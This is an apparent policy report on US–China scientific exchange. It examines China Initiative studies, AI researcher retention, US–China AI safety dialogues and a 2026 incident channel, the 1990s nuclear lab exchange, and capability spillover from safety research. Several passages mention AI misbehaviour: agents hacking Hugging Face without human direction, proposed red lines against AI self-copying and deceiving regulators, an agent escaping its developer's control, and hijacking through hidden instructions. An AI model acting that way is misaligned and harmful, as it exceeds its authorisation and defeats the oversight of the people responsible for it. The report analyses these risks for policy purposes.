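**American policies** also overlapped. The NIH investigations, the China Initiative and the trade war all began in 2018, when the State Department also shortened visas for Chinese graduate students in some sensitive fields. No study of yearly publication counts can separate the effects of measures introduced within months of each other. Aghion and colleagues say they use "China Initiative" as a label for all the new 2018 restrictions on joint research. Proclamation 10043, the 2020 visa ban, affected the last part of the data.

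The third is **China's own pull**. Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* dates the country's talent programmes from 2006, followed by the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 and a version for younger scientists in 2011. Chinese research budgets grew quickly over the same period. The rising share of departing scientists who chose China suggests that these attractions mattered, since someone who only wanted to escape American investigators could have gone to Canada or Britain. In March 2020 the Chinese government also stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals, which could have reduced joint papers without any American pressure.

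The studies are therefore fairly good evidence that worsening relations with China harmed research, especially the work of scientists of Chinese descent and those with Chinese collaborators. They are much weaker evidence of how much harm the China Initiative did by itself.

### AI researchers mostly stayed

None of the four studies reports separate results for AI, but other researchers have tracked individual AI scientists. Carnegie Endowment (2025) started from 675 authors who had papers accepted at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of these, 100 worked at American institutions and came from China, judging by where they earned their first degree.

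By 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions. Ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities and three to other countries, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). Those six years included most of the China Initiative, the pandemic and the start of President Trump's second term. A loss of 13 people, or a little over 2% a year, does not look like an exodus. But the Carnegie researchers described those who returned to China as "very high impact", so the loss may be more serious than its size suggests.

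A sample of 100 people with no comparison group can't show whether the scrutiny made anyone leave. The sample also included only people who already had good positions in 2019, so it leaves out students who never came. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that the shrinking supply of new students might eventually matter more than the departures. Flynn's results fit that concern, since enrolment fell by a much larger proportion than the share of graduates who stayed did.

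American institutions came to depend more on Chinese AI researchers while the China Initiative was running. In 2019, 27% of the top AI researchers at American institutions were from China and 31% were from the United States, according to ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI* (2025). MacroPolo estimates that by 2022 the Chinese share was 38%, slightly above the American share. The increase might have been larger without the scrutiny, but fear evidently did not stop large numbers of Chinese researchers from building careers in American AI.

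The number of leading AI researchers working in China has also grown. Peng's *Meet some Chinese AI scientists dominating field's global top 100* reports on a ranking that places half of the top 100 in China and another 10 of Chinese origin in the United States. A UN investment office in China and a Shenzhen data company compiled the ranking from high-impact papers, so it will tend to miss people at American AI companies that publish little.

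Joint work has declined more clearly than the number of Chinese researchers in American AI. The Quincy Institute's figure of a 54% fall in joint papers on advanced neural networks covers a decade, so the fall can't be attributed to any one policy. US–Chinese collaboration across a wider set of critical technologies peaked in 2019, according to *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, published by an Australian defence think tank in The Strategist. The United States was still China's largest research partner, however.

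AI researchers in the two countries may therefore be working together less even though most Chinese scientists in American AI have stayed. This would make sense if joint papers attract suspicion and a job at an American company does not. Flynn and colleagues cite Sim and Hong (2025), who found that tensions led highly skilled Chinese immigrants in private companies to work harder. Many AI researchers work in companies, so the decline in output among academics may not apply to them.

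Student numbers also look better than the four studies might suggest. The total from China peaked in 2019/20, so it was still growing throughout the period in which Flynn's team found a 15% fall in the likelihood of enrolling. Both can be true because the total includes undergraduates and master's students, and the 15% is relative to what would otherwise have happened.

### Leaks prevented

None of the four studies measures whether the scrutiny reduced leaks of sensitive research, as it was meant to. Publication databases don't record leaks that were prevented. The FBI may know of some that it stopped, but it has reasons to keep them secret. Even a fall in detected theft would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that fewer people were stealing or that investigators were catching fewer of them.

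Opponents of the China Initiative have pointed to how little it uncovered. Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the Science journals, argued in the editorial *The China Initiative must end* that there was very little evidence, if any, that trade secrets had been passed on. This is largely fair for the university cases, but it does not settle whether the initiative prevented anything, because a scientist who turned down a Chinese contract for fear of prosecution would not appear in any court record.

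There is some evidence that risky partnerships existed. The 2022 version of Jia's paper cites a study by Stoff and Tiffert (2021), who searched scientific publications and found American institutions working with Chinese partners affiliated with the military. Some partners were on the Entity List or involved in mass surveillance. These findings show reason for concern, but not how much useful knowledge changed hands or how many such projects the scrutiny ended.

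Chinese researchers lost access to valuable colleagues, and more of them than Americans were exposed to the shock. In 2018, 146,000 Chinese researchers worked with Americans, while 99,000 Americans worked with Chinese partners. The damage to Chinese output was greatest in fields such as materials science, energy, pharmacology and chemical engineering. Someone who wants to slow China down might treat Aghion's results as a measure of success. Slower work on materials might delay a weapon, but it is hard to see how fewer good papers in pharmacology make the United States safer. The partnerships had also been producing research that both countries could use.

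CSIS says that limiting China's access to research may be desirable for security whatever the wider effects, but that policymakers should know what harm it does. Flynn and colleagues likewise accept that the harm must be weighed against national security. That is reasonable, but nobody can weigh the two when only the harm has been measured. The security benefit could be very large, since preventing the theft of a single weapon design might outweigh thousands of lost citations, or it could be close to zero.

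The estimates are still useful for comparing broad measures with narrow ones. NIH raised concerns about 246 scientists, while Jia's exposed group contained 35,140, or about 143 for each of them. If the investigations caused even half of that group's estimated loss, most of it fell on people whom nobody had accused of anything, in fields where researchers publish nearly everything they find. To justify that, the investigations would have to have prevented serious losses among a few hundred people or deterred many others. An inquiry limited to scientists whose work was sensitive and whose foreign ties looked suspicious would need to prevent far less, provided that other scientists could see they were not its targets.

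## US–China contacts on AI safety and what limits them

Contacts on AI safety are a small part of US–China scientific exchange. They include joint papers, an international scientific report and Track II meetings, where scientists and former officials talk without speaking for their governments. The governments also hold direct (Track I) talks, which have picked up since President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

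### Joint papers

China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and has remained so since (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). American researchers still write a large majority of their safety papers without a foreign co-author.

China's lead is not surprising, since it is also American scientists' largest foreign partner overall. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the figures were incomplete, so the ranking covers only the years before the Commerce Department listed Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and before the funding bans of 2026. Nobody has published a comparable count to show whether joint safety papers have since declined.

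Companies have fewer links between the US and China. The best-known is Microsoft Research Asia, set up in Beijing in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. This was capability research, and Microsoft published it, so both American and Chinese developers could use it.

### Unofficial meetings and a shared report

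The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the main Track II meetings on the dangers of advanced AI. Leading Chinese and Western scientists have attended them since the first, at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, where participants called for coordinated global action on AI risks. At the next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or deceiving regulators (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*).

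These statements are not binding, and the scientists who sign them already take the risks seriously. Unofficial contacts can still reach people in power. In 2023, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger discussed AI risks with President Xi Jinping in Beijing.

Another Track II dialogue deals with military uses of AI and how to prevent accidents. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run it since 2019 with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. That centre is the only part of Tsinghua on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list, which rules out defence funding for joint research with listed institutions. The listing probably does not stop the meetings, since attending a dialogue is not joint research, but it gives American academics with defence grants a reason to stay away.

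The International AI Safety Report is a broad review of the evidence, written by independent experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025, and its advisory panel included nominees of both the US and Chinese governments. Because the report summarises research that is already public, it raises few security problems but can't replace joint experiments or the exchange of unpublished findings.

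The two countries' official concerns overlap enough to give them something to discuss. Siddiqui's team compared 44 policy and company documents and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy, with strong agreement on some questions, including how much users should know about an AI system. The comparison has weaknesses. About twice as many documents were Chinese as American, the researchers did not formally measure how consistently they classified the passages, and they finished before President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues, and so has an interest in finding common ground. Even if the findings are right, two governments that both say AI should be reliable can still disagree about which tests to run or who should see the results.

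### Government talks from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials joined multilateral efforts on AI safety before holding talks of their own. At a British summit in November 2023, both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI might cause catastrophic harm. China also co-sponsored a US-led United Nations resolution on safe AI in 2024. China did not join the governments' statement at the Seoul summit that May, but the Chinese company Zhipu signed the safety commitments that companies made there.

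The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on the technology. The Biden administration never held a second round.

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe the agreement as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the White House statement at the time covered only the decision to use the weapons. Under that wording, either military could still use AI to analyse warnings of an attack or recommend targets, as long as a person gave the order.

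The second Trump administration at first dismissed AI safety. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Attitudes changed in 2026 after Anthropic's April release of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face without human direction.

Accounts differ on how much the two presidents settled in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that they agreed to a new round of government talks on AI safety. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, say the idea came up but the two sides did not formalise it. The two governments published few details.

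At a meeting in New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion. Beijing had most wanted to reopen those controls.

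China's Commerce Ministry called the New York meeting the "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It was the first within the two countries' trade consultations, but they had already held talks on AI in Geneva. The change of setting matters because diplomats and national security officials led the Geneva talks, while trade negotiators discuss AI in the same meetings as tariffs and rare earths.

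The two presidents approved the plan at a summit in Washington later that week. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, in texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the next exchange would happen by November, and China's State Council said it would happen in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text, however, calls it AI.

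The United States and China also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

### How the incident channel might work

Neither government has explained what counts as an incident, what a warning would contain or how the other side should respond to one. In mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

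The agents in the Hugging Face attack were American, so any warning to China would have had to come from Washington. To be useful, it would have had to include how the agents broke in and what Chinese officials should look for on their own networks, but the same information could have helped China's hackers. A vaguer warning would have revealed less, but it might only have caused alarm. American officials would also have depended on OpenAI to tell them what had happened. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the lack of private-sector involvement was a key gap in the plan.

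Earlier hotlines between the two countries have a poor record, and a hotline is of little use if angry leaders choose not to answer it. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

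Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy is more hopeful. Sun argues that the two sides can use the channel without trusting each other, as long as they accept that they share some vulnerabilities. Named contacts and agreed categories of incident could then help them work out early whether an incident was an accident. That seems right for a runaway AI agent, which neither government would want. It is less convincing for an attack that one government suspects the other of ordering, because a denial through the channel would prove nothing.

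### Did the November round meet?

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep people in control of the technology.

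There is no public evidence that the promised session took place. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the department in charge. A caption in Gilad Abiri's 24 November article in the Chinese business publication Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a date, a list of delegates or any results. The session may have been postponed or held in private. Bessent, who had said the presidents' 19 November meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, may also have counted that meeting as the session.

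That meeting produced one reported agreement on AI, and the evidence for it comes from the American side. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement. It says Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained by 28 November how the military agreement would work.

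*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports a wider agreement, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and the Xinhua account does not support its report. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

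### Where American security rules get in the way

Government officials can meet their Chinese counterparts regardless of restricted-party lists, but university scientists have to consider their grants, their visas and their employers' lawyers. The table separates what is documented about these pressures from what people can only infer about AI safety.

| Pressure | Documented | Inferred for AI safety |
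|---|---|---|
| Listed Chinese participants | The Commerce Department listed Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2025 | Americans have become less willing to invite them or send them unpublished work |
| Visas | The State Department named AI as a field not exempt from Proclamation 10043 | Some Chinese safety researchers never apply to American laboratories |
| Lawyers' caution | In 2026 the NeurIPS conference briefly turned away more Chinese institutions than it needed to | Organisers of small safety workshops do the same |
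| Funders' reluctance | Universities ended more than 80 collaborations after the Pentagon's audits | Some of these involved AI safety |
| Personal risk | In a survey, 72% of researchers of Chinese descent did not feel safe | They avoid arranging contacts with China |

The evidence is strongest for listed participants, because the lists include organisations that had already taken part in safety work. The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List eight months after the company signed the Seoul commitments. The Beijing Academy helped organise the 2024 meeting that produced the red lines, and the department listed it a year later. Americans now generally need a licence to send either of them unpublished test questions. Bessent's officials may want to compare methods for testing models, but some of the most relevant Chinese experts work at organisations that American scientists have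 been told to treat with suspicion.

The visa ban affects long stays more than meetings, because someone attending a two-day workshop would usually apply for a business visa, which the ban does not cover. Chinese applicants for business visas can still face long security checks. The first four International Dialogues took place in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The organisers may have been avoiding the United States, or they may just have preferred neutral ground or had willing hosts elsewhere.

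Funding rules may also matter less for AI safety than for other fields, because private foundations pay for much of the work and the National Science Foundation's ban would not apply to them. A foundation might still fear that a grant involving Chinese scientists would attract a congressional inquiry. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because foundations rarely explain publicly why they turned a project down.

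Personal risk could do more damage than these numbers suggest. Chinese-born researchers in the United States are often the people who know scientists in both countries and can explain each side's work in the other's language. If a few of them decide that organising a workshop in Shanghai is not worth the risk of being questioned at the airport, the workshop may not happen. The survey did not cover safety work, and nobody has measured how many contacts have been lost this way.

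### China's own limits

The Chinese government also restricts these contacts. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared visitors might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive to use in negotiations, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive in 2018 at Washington's request. Those who did travel were told to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, what they had done and whom they had met.

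These instructions were guidance to particular people and companies, not a published ban, so it is hard to know how widely they apply. Still, an American who meets the head of a Chinese AI company should assume that officials in Beijing will receive an account of the conversation. The guidance also gives organisers a reason to hold meetings in China, where Chinese researchers can attend without leaving the country. American guests then have to consider their employers' rules on travelling there.

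China's Ministry of State Security warns citizens about foreign spies in much the same terms as the FBI. In August 2023 it publicised the cases of two Chinese people it said the CIA had recruited while they were studying in Japan and Italy. A revised counter-espionage law, which had taken effect the previous month, extended the definition of spying from state secrets to any documents or data "related to national security and interests". That phrase is broad enough to make a careful scientist hesitate before discussing a Chinese AI model's weaknesses with an American.

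Chinese organisations may also need official approval to send personal information or "important data" abroad. In 2024 the government exempted data produced in academic cooperation, provided it contains neither. A published set of test questions should therefore be easy to share. Researchers studying how people misuse a chatbot need records of real users' conversations, which are much more likely to require approval or careful editing.

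China's commerce and science ministries have proposed controlling exports of AI knowledge by adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries said they wanted to stop AI from escaping control or spreading improperly, and that they would allow normal international exchanges. If the proposal takes effect, a joint project could need clearance from both governments, each checking that its own scientists were not giving too much away.

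The evidence that these Chinese rules exist is stronger than the evidence that they have stopped safety work. After the travel guidance became public, Chinese scientists continued to attend the International Dialogues, including the one in Shanghai in July 2025. But people in China or the United States who quietly decline an invitation leave no record.

### Do the talks serve Beijing?

Sceptics in Washington make two arguments against the talks. The first is that China uses them to gather intelligence. When American experts explain how they test a model for dangerous abilities, they also reveal which abilities they have found and which worry them. Chinese participants may have to report what they hear, as the travel guidance suggests. The second argument is that the talks slow American policy. If officials postpone an export control to protect the next meeting, Beijing gains time simply by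 agreeing to attend.

The record so far gives the second argument little support. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on 8 September, twelve days before Bessent met He Lifeng in New York. The Commerce Department announced its new limits on renting advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Washington evidently saw no need to choose between talks and restrictions. Sceptics do reasonably worry that, because the same officials negotiate AI safety, tariffs and rare earths, either government could offer a concession on one to win something on another.

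The intelligence argument is harder to test because nobody outside the governments knows what participants have learned. Former US officials reply that Washington learns from the talks too. Jeannette Chu, who oversaw export-control matters at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going", according to Chow. Without it, Chu argued, Americans would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

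Chu is right that both sides learn. The United States may have more to gain from official meetings, since American companies publish a lot about how they test their models and Chinese officials can read it without attending. But Chu's argument would also worry a Chinese security officer. If former American officials defend the talks as a way to find weaknesses, Beijing has good reason to send diplomats who know little about the technology and keep its best engineers at home. The two governments could then keep meeting without the people who could tell them whether a model is safe.

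## Nuclear safety exchanges with rivals and the 1999 spy scare

In the 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union how to lock a nuclear weapon against unauthorised use. In the 1990s American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on ways to guard nuclear material, until a spy scare ended the exchange in 1999. The laboratory exchange is the closer precedent for US–China cooperation on AI safety, though people who want that cooperation often cite the Soviet case.

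### Permissive action links

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The weapon cannot arm until someone enters the right code, so a rogue officer or a thief can't set it off without the code. A government has good reason to want its rival to use PALs, because one unauthorised launch could start a war that neither side intended.

The United States shared basic permissive action link (PAL) designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues. They say this was possible because both countries would clearly benefit from preventing accidental escalation, and because early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. A Soviet engineer who understood the principle could design a lock for Soviet weapons. Sharing detailed American drawings would have been much riskier, because they would have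 shown how the lock connected to the warhead and perhaps how to bypass it.

China later asked for the same help and did not get it. Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes the episode in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. In 1982 his predecessor Harold Agnew, by then a private citizen, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur and brought back a request for PAL technology. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reading was debatable, since the treaty's ban on assistance is meant to prevent new nuclear powers and China had tested its first bomb in 1964.

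The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a broader explanation in *Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 article in the European Journal of International Relations. He compares American decisions about sharing nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia. A country can share a simple technology by describing the idea, but sharing a complex one also requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working together and can't fully write down. To pass that on, scientists from both sides need long contact and enough trust to discuss details without giving away weapon designs. By the 1990s the locks were much more complex than those of the early 1960s, and according to Ding, American and Chinese scientists had not built the relationship needed to share them.

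Hecker's history supports the point about relationships but suggests that politics did a lot to prevent them. American and Russian weapons scientists worked together fairly freely in the 1990s. Chinese scientists wanted a similar arrangement, but Washington allowed a much narrower one.

### What the laboratories did together

In October 1994 Hecker visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues had concluded that Chinese weapons relied more on careful handling than on built-in safety features. Hecker recommended joint work on basic science, nonproliferation, the conversion of defence research to civilian uses, and weapons safety, which particularly interested his hosts. The State Department at first limited the programme to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material, which excluded weapons safety. Officials were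 worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

The lab-to-lab program's main project was a demonstration near Beijing in July 1998 of how to protect and track nuclear material. Prindle (1998), a manager at Sandia, one of the three American laboratories involved, describes the plans in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. The Chinese institutes supplied a vault-like room, real nuclear material and the instruments to measure it, while the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. Such a system can detect an intruder, and it can also catch an insider who removes small amounts, because the measurements stop matching the records.

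The scientists also compared computer models of the atmosphere, which can help trace radioactive particles back to a nuclear test. In August 1997 they held a workshop in Beijing on how weapons scientists can help enforce export controls. Eighteen Chinese scientists traveled 28 hours to attend, and the US embassy valued the workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear industry.

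*The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critique edited by Michael May and published by Stanford University, describes the security rules. A group of officials from across the US government approved every topic in advance. Counterintelligence staff checked Chinese visitors' backgrounds, briefed American travellers before each trip and questioned them afterwards. The Americans brought their own interpreters and spoke English in China even if they knew Chinese. Chinese visitors could not enter classified areas, apart from the laboratory director's office. Each country paid its own costs. At its peak, the programme occupied the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory.

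China also withheld information. The Americans proposed a joint study of tremors from mining explosions, which would have helped monitors tell a mine blast from a secret nuclear test. The Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests declined, because the data might have helped outsiders work out the size of past tests.

That fear was reasonable. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), earlier American visitors had gathered information about the geology and depth of the test tunnels, which later let the United States estimate the size of Chinese explosions more precisely. Agnew had taken rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyse. Of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990, three worked in foreign intelligence analysis, and Hecker says their hosts knew that only the other two were weapons scientists. So the best-documented intelligence gain from these contacts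 went to the United States.

### The Cox Report and its critics

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. The committee turned to the weapons laboratories that October, after its staff learned of a leak. In 1995 an informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan with evidence that China had details of the W-88, a compact warhead carried on American submarine missiles.

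The committee approved its classified report unanimously on 30 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*, and released a declassified version in May 1999. John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, later wrote that it had run short of time and that the record on nuclear espionage was "much thinner" than the one on satellites (Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*).

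The table sets the committee's main nuclear claims beside the Stanford critics' replies.

| Cox committee | Stanford critics |
|---|---|
| China stole design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles | The only public evidence was one informant's material about one system |
| China would use the stolen information in its next generation of weapons | It was extremely unlikely that China could field a new generation without nuclear tests |
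| Stolen computer models could speed up China's weapons work | They could help, but would not be enough to field a new design |
| Security at the laboratories did not meet even minimal standards | The committee did not define those standards or say which lapses had occurred |
| Laboratory visits helped China gather intelligence and target American scientists | Officials had controlled the exchange from the start, and there was no evidence that it had helped China's weapons programme |

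The critics were not neutral, since May had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and Marco Di Capua, who wrote the chapter on the exchange, worked there on Chinese affairs. The critics acknowledged that some of the committee's evidence might still be classified. Their reply on laboratory security is weaker than it looks, because they also cite a separate review, led by the former senator Warren Rudman, that found the Energy Department had a dismal record of resisting security measures.

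A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the director of central intelligence. According to Hecker's summary of its April 1999 findings, the panel agreed with Cox that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, including basic design information on the W-88. It concluded that this had probably sped up China's work by helping its scientists concentrate on the most promising approaches. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It found no sign of the information in the weapons China had deployed, which supported Cox's critics, who argued that little had yet come of the theft.

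None of this shows that the exchange was the source. The joint workshops began in 1996, a year after the informant came forward, so the programme can hardly have supplied the W-88 information. Chinese scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978, and those earlier visits might have supplied it, but nobody has proved that. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist and one of the critics, also objected that the committee had not weighed the drawbacks of scientific contact against the benefits (Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*).

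Hecker's account contains a better argument for caution than the committee made. He believes Chinese weapons scientists cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories worked, including how they trained people and checked computer codes against experiments. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines. Rules about classified information cannot stop a visitor from learning how a good laboratory runs. Still, much of this knowledge reached China through scientists who had trained at American universities, and the academy did most of its rebuilding after the exchange ended.

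### Wen Ho Lee

On 6 March 1999 The New York Times reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had fired the scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Nine months later prosecutors charged him with moving large amounts of restricted data to an easily accessible computer, but not with giving any of it to China. They nevertheless persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail, arguing that his release would gravely threaten the nuclear balance.

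The espionage case collapsed in 2000, when Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information and the judge apologised to him and released him. The New York Times later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker thinks the Cox Report did great harm but still calls Lee's security violations "egregious". In several China Initiative cases two decades later, the government also suspected a scientist of spying but proved something else.

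### How the exchange ended

China ended the exchange after American politicians had attacked it. In February 1999, after the committee's first conclusions became public, Chinese institutes began postponing visits and joint projects. A senior Chinese diplomat withdrew from a meeting at Sandia, saying that a Chinese official's presence would inflame passions further.

The accusations had also humiliated the Chinese scientists. Hu Side, who had led the weapons academy, told Hecker that many people in China believed the Cox Report and concluded that their country's nuclear pioneers had relied on stolen work. When the two sides discussed resuming the exchange in 2004, the Chinese general in charge of weapons research asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials in the George W. Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "mutually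 beneficial", and the weapons laboratories never resumed the programme.

Civilian cooperation recovered. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material, and in 2016 they opened a nuclear security training centre outside the city. Official work on nuclear security has since stopped as well, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that held unofficial talks at the centre in July.

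Hecker's review of Russian sources found that China's weapons scientists began working with Russian weapons institutes in the early 1990s and were still doing so in 2020, mostly on science relevant to weapons rather than on safety. The United States lost one of its few views into China's weapons programme but did not isolate the programme.

### What carries over to AI

The reason for sharing PALs applies to some AI risks. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control in China, it could attack computers in the United States, so Americans would benefit from helping Chinese developers contain it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws this comparison and adds that contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. But it suggests that discussing risk management and incident reporting may be safer than discussing technical subjects.

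The laboratory exchange suggests this may be too cautious. Guarding nuclear material is a technical subject, but knowing how to do it helps little in designing a warhead. It is harder to say whether AI safety has subjects that are as easy to separate from capabilities.

Ding's distinction also applies, but with a different result. The United States had to decide to tell the Soviet Union about PALs, whereas Chinese developers can already read many basic AI safety ideas in published papers. But papers can't give them the tacit knowledge of how to make a safety test work on a large model. Gaining that knowledge takes the kind of contact that American security rules now discourage.

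Governments ran nuclear weapons work and kept it secret from the start. American scientists knew from classification rules which facts they could not discuss, and a single group of officials could approve a list of topics for all three laboratories. AI has no comparable boundary between what researchers can and cannot discuss. Competing companies hold its most valuable secrets, so a government that agreed to an exchange would need those companies to take part.

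A leak of AI methods could also do damage sooner than a leak of warhead designs. China would have needed nuclear tests to be confident in a new warhead based on stolen designs, and it stopped testing in 1996. A company that learns a better way to train an AI model can try it as soon as it has the chips. But AI methods go out of date quickly, so a single leak may not be valuable for long.

The political risk is the part of this history that applies most directly to AI exchanges. The organisers of the laboratory exchange knew from the start that participants might be accused of spying, and they controlled the work more tightly than most university AI projects could. The programme still ended once Congress and the press had linked Chinese visitors to stolen warhead designs. An AI exchange would face the same danger, and a company or university could withdraw from it much more easily than a government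 laboratory could.

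## Can AI safety research be shared without sharing capabilities?

AI safety research is harder to separate from capabilities research than guarding nuclear material is from designing a warhead. Some of it has also made AI systems more capable, an effect called capability spillover, so a government that shares safety research with a rival may unintentionally help the rival build more capable systems.

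### Why the two are hard to separate

The best-known example of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers show people pairs of answers from a model and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer. The method made models less likely to produce abuse or dangerous instructions. It also made them much better at doing what users asked, which turned them into products people would pay for. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique that also improved performance.

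This overlap is hard to avoid because people like competent answers. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that training a model to satisfy human preferences largely means training it to be smarter.

Safety testing also spills over into capabilities. To learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon, testers have to draw out its full ability, because a weak attempt might miss a danger. The techniques they use, known as elicitation, work equally well on a customer's tasks. Bucknall's team gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

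Safety research can make a model more useful to an army even if it adds nothing to the model's intelligence. A commander will hesitate to rely on a system that misreads orders or that an enemy can hijack with hidden instructions. Businesses have similar worries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from China, the United States and other countries, calls reliability and security concerns "leading bottlenecks" to the use of AI agents. Research that resolves these concerns therefore helps a rival put its AI to use.

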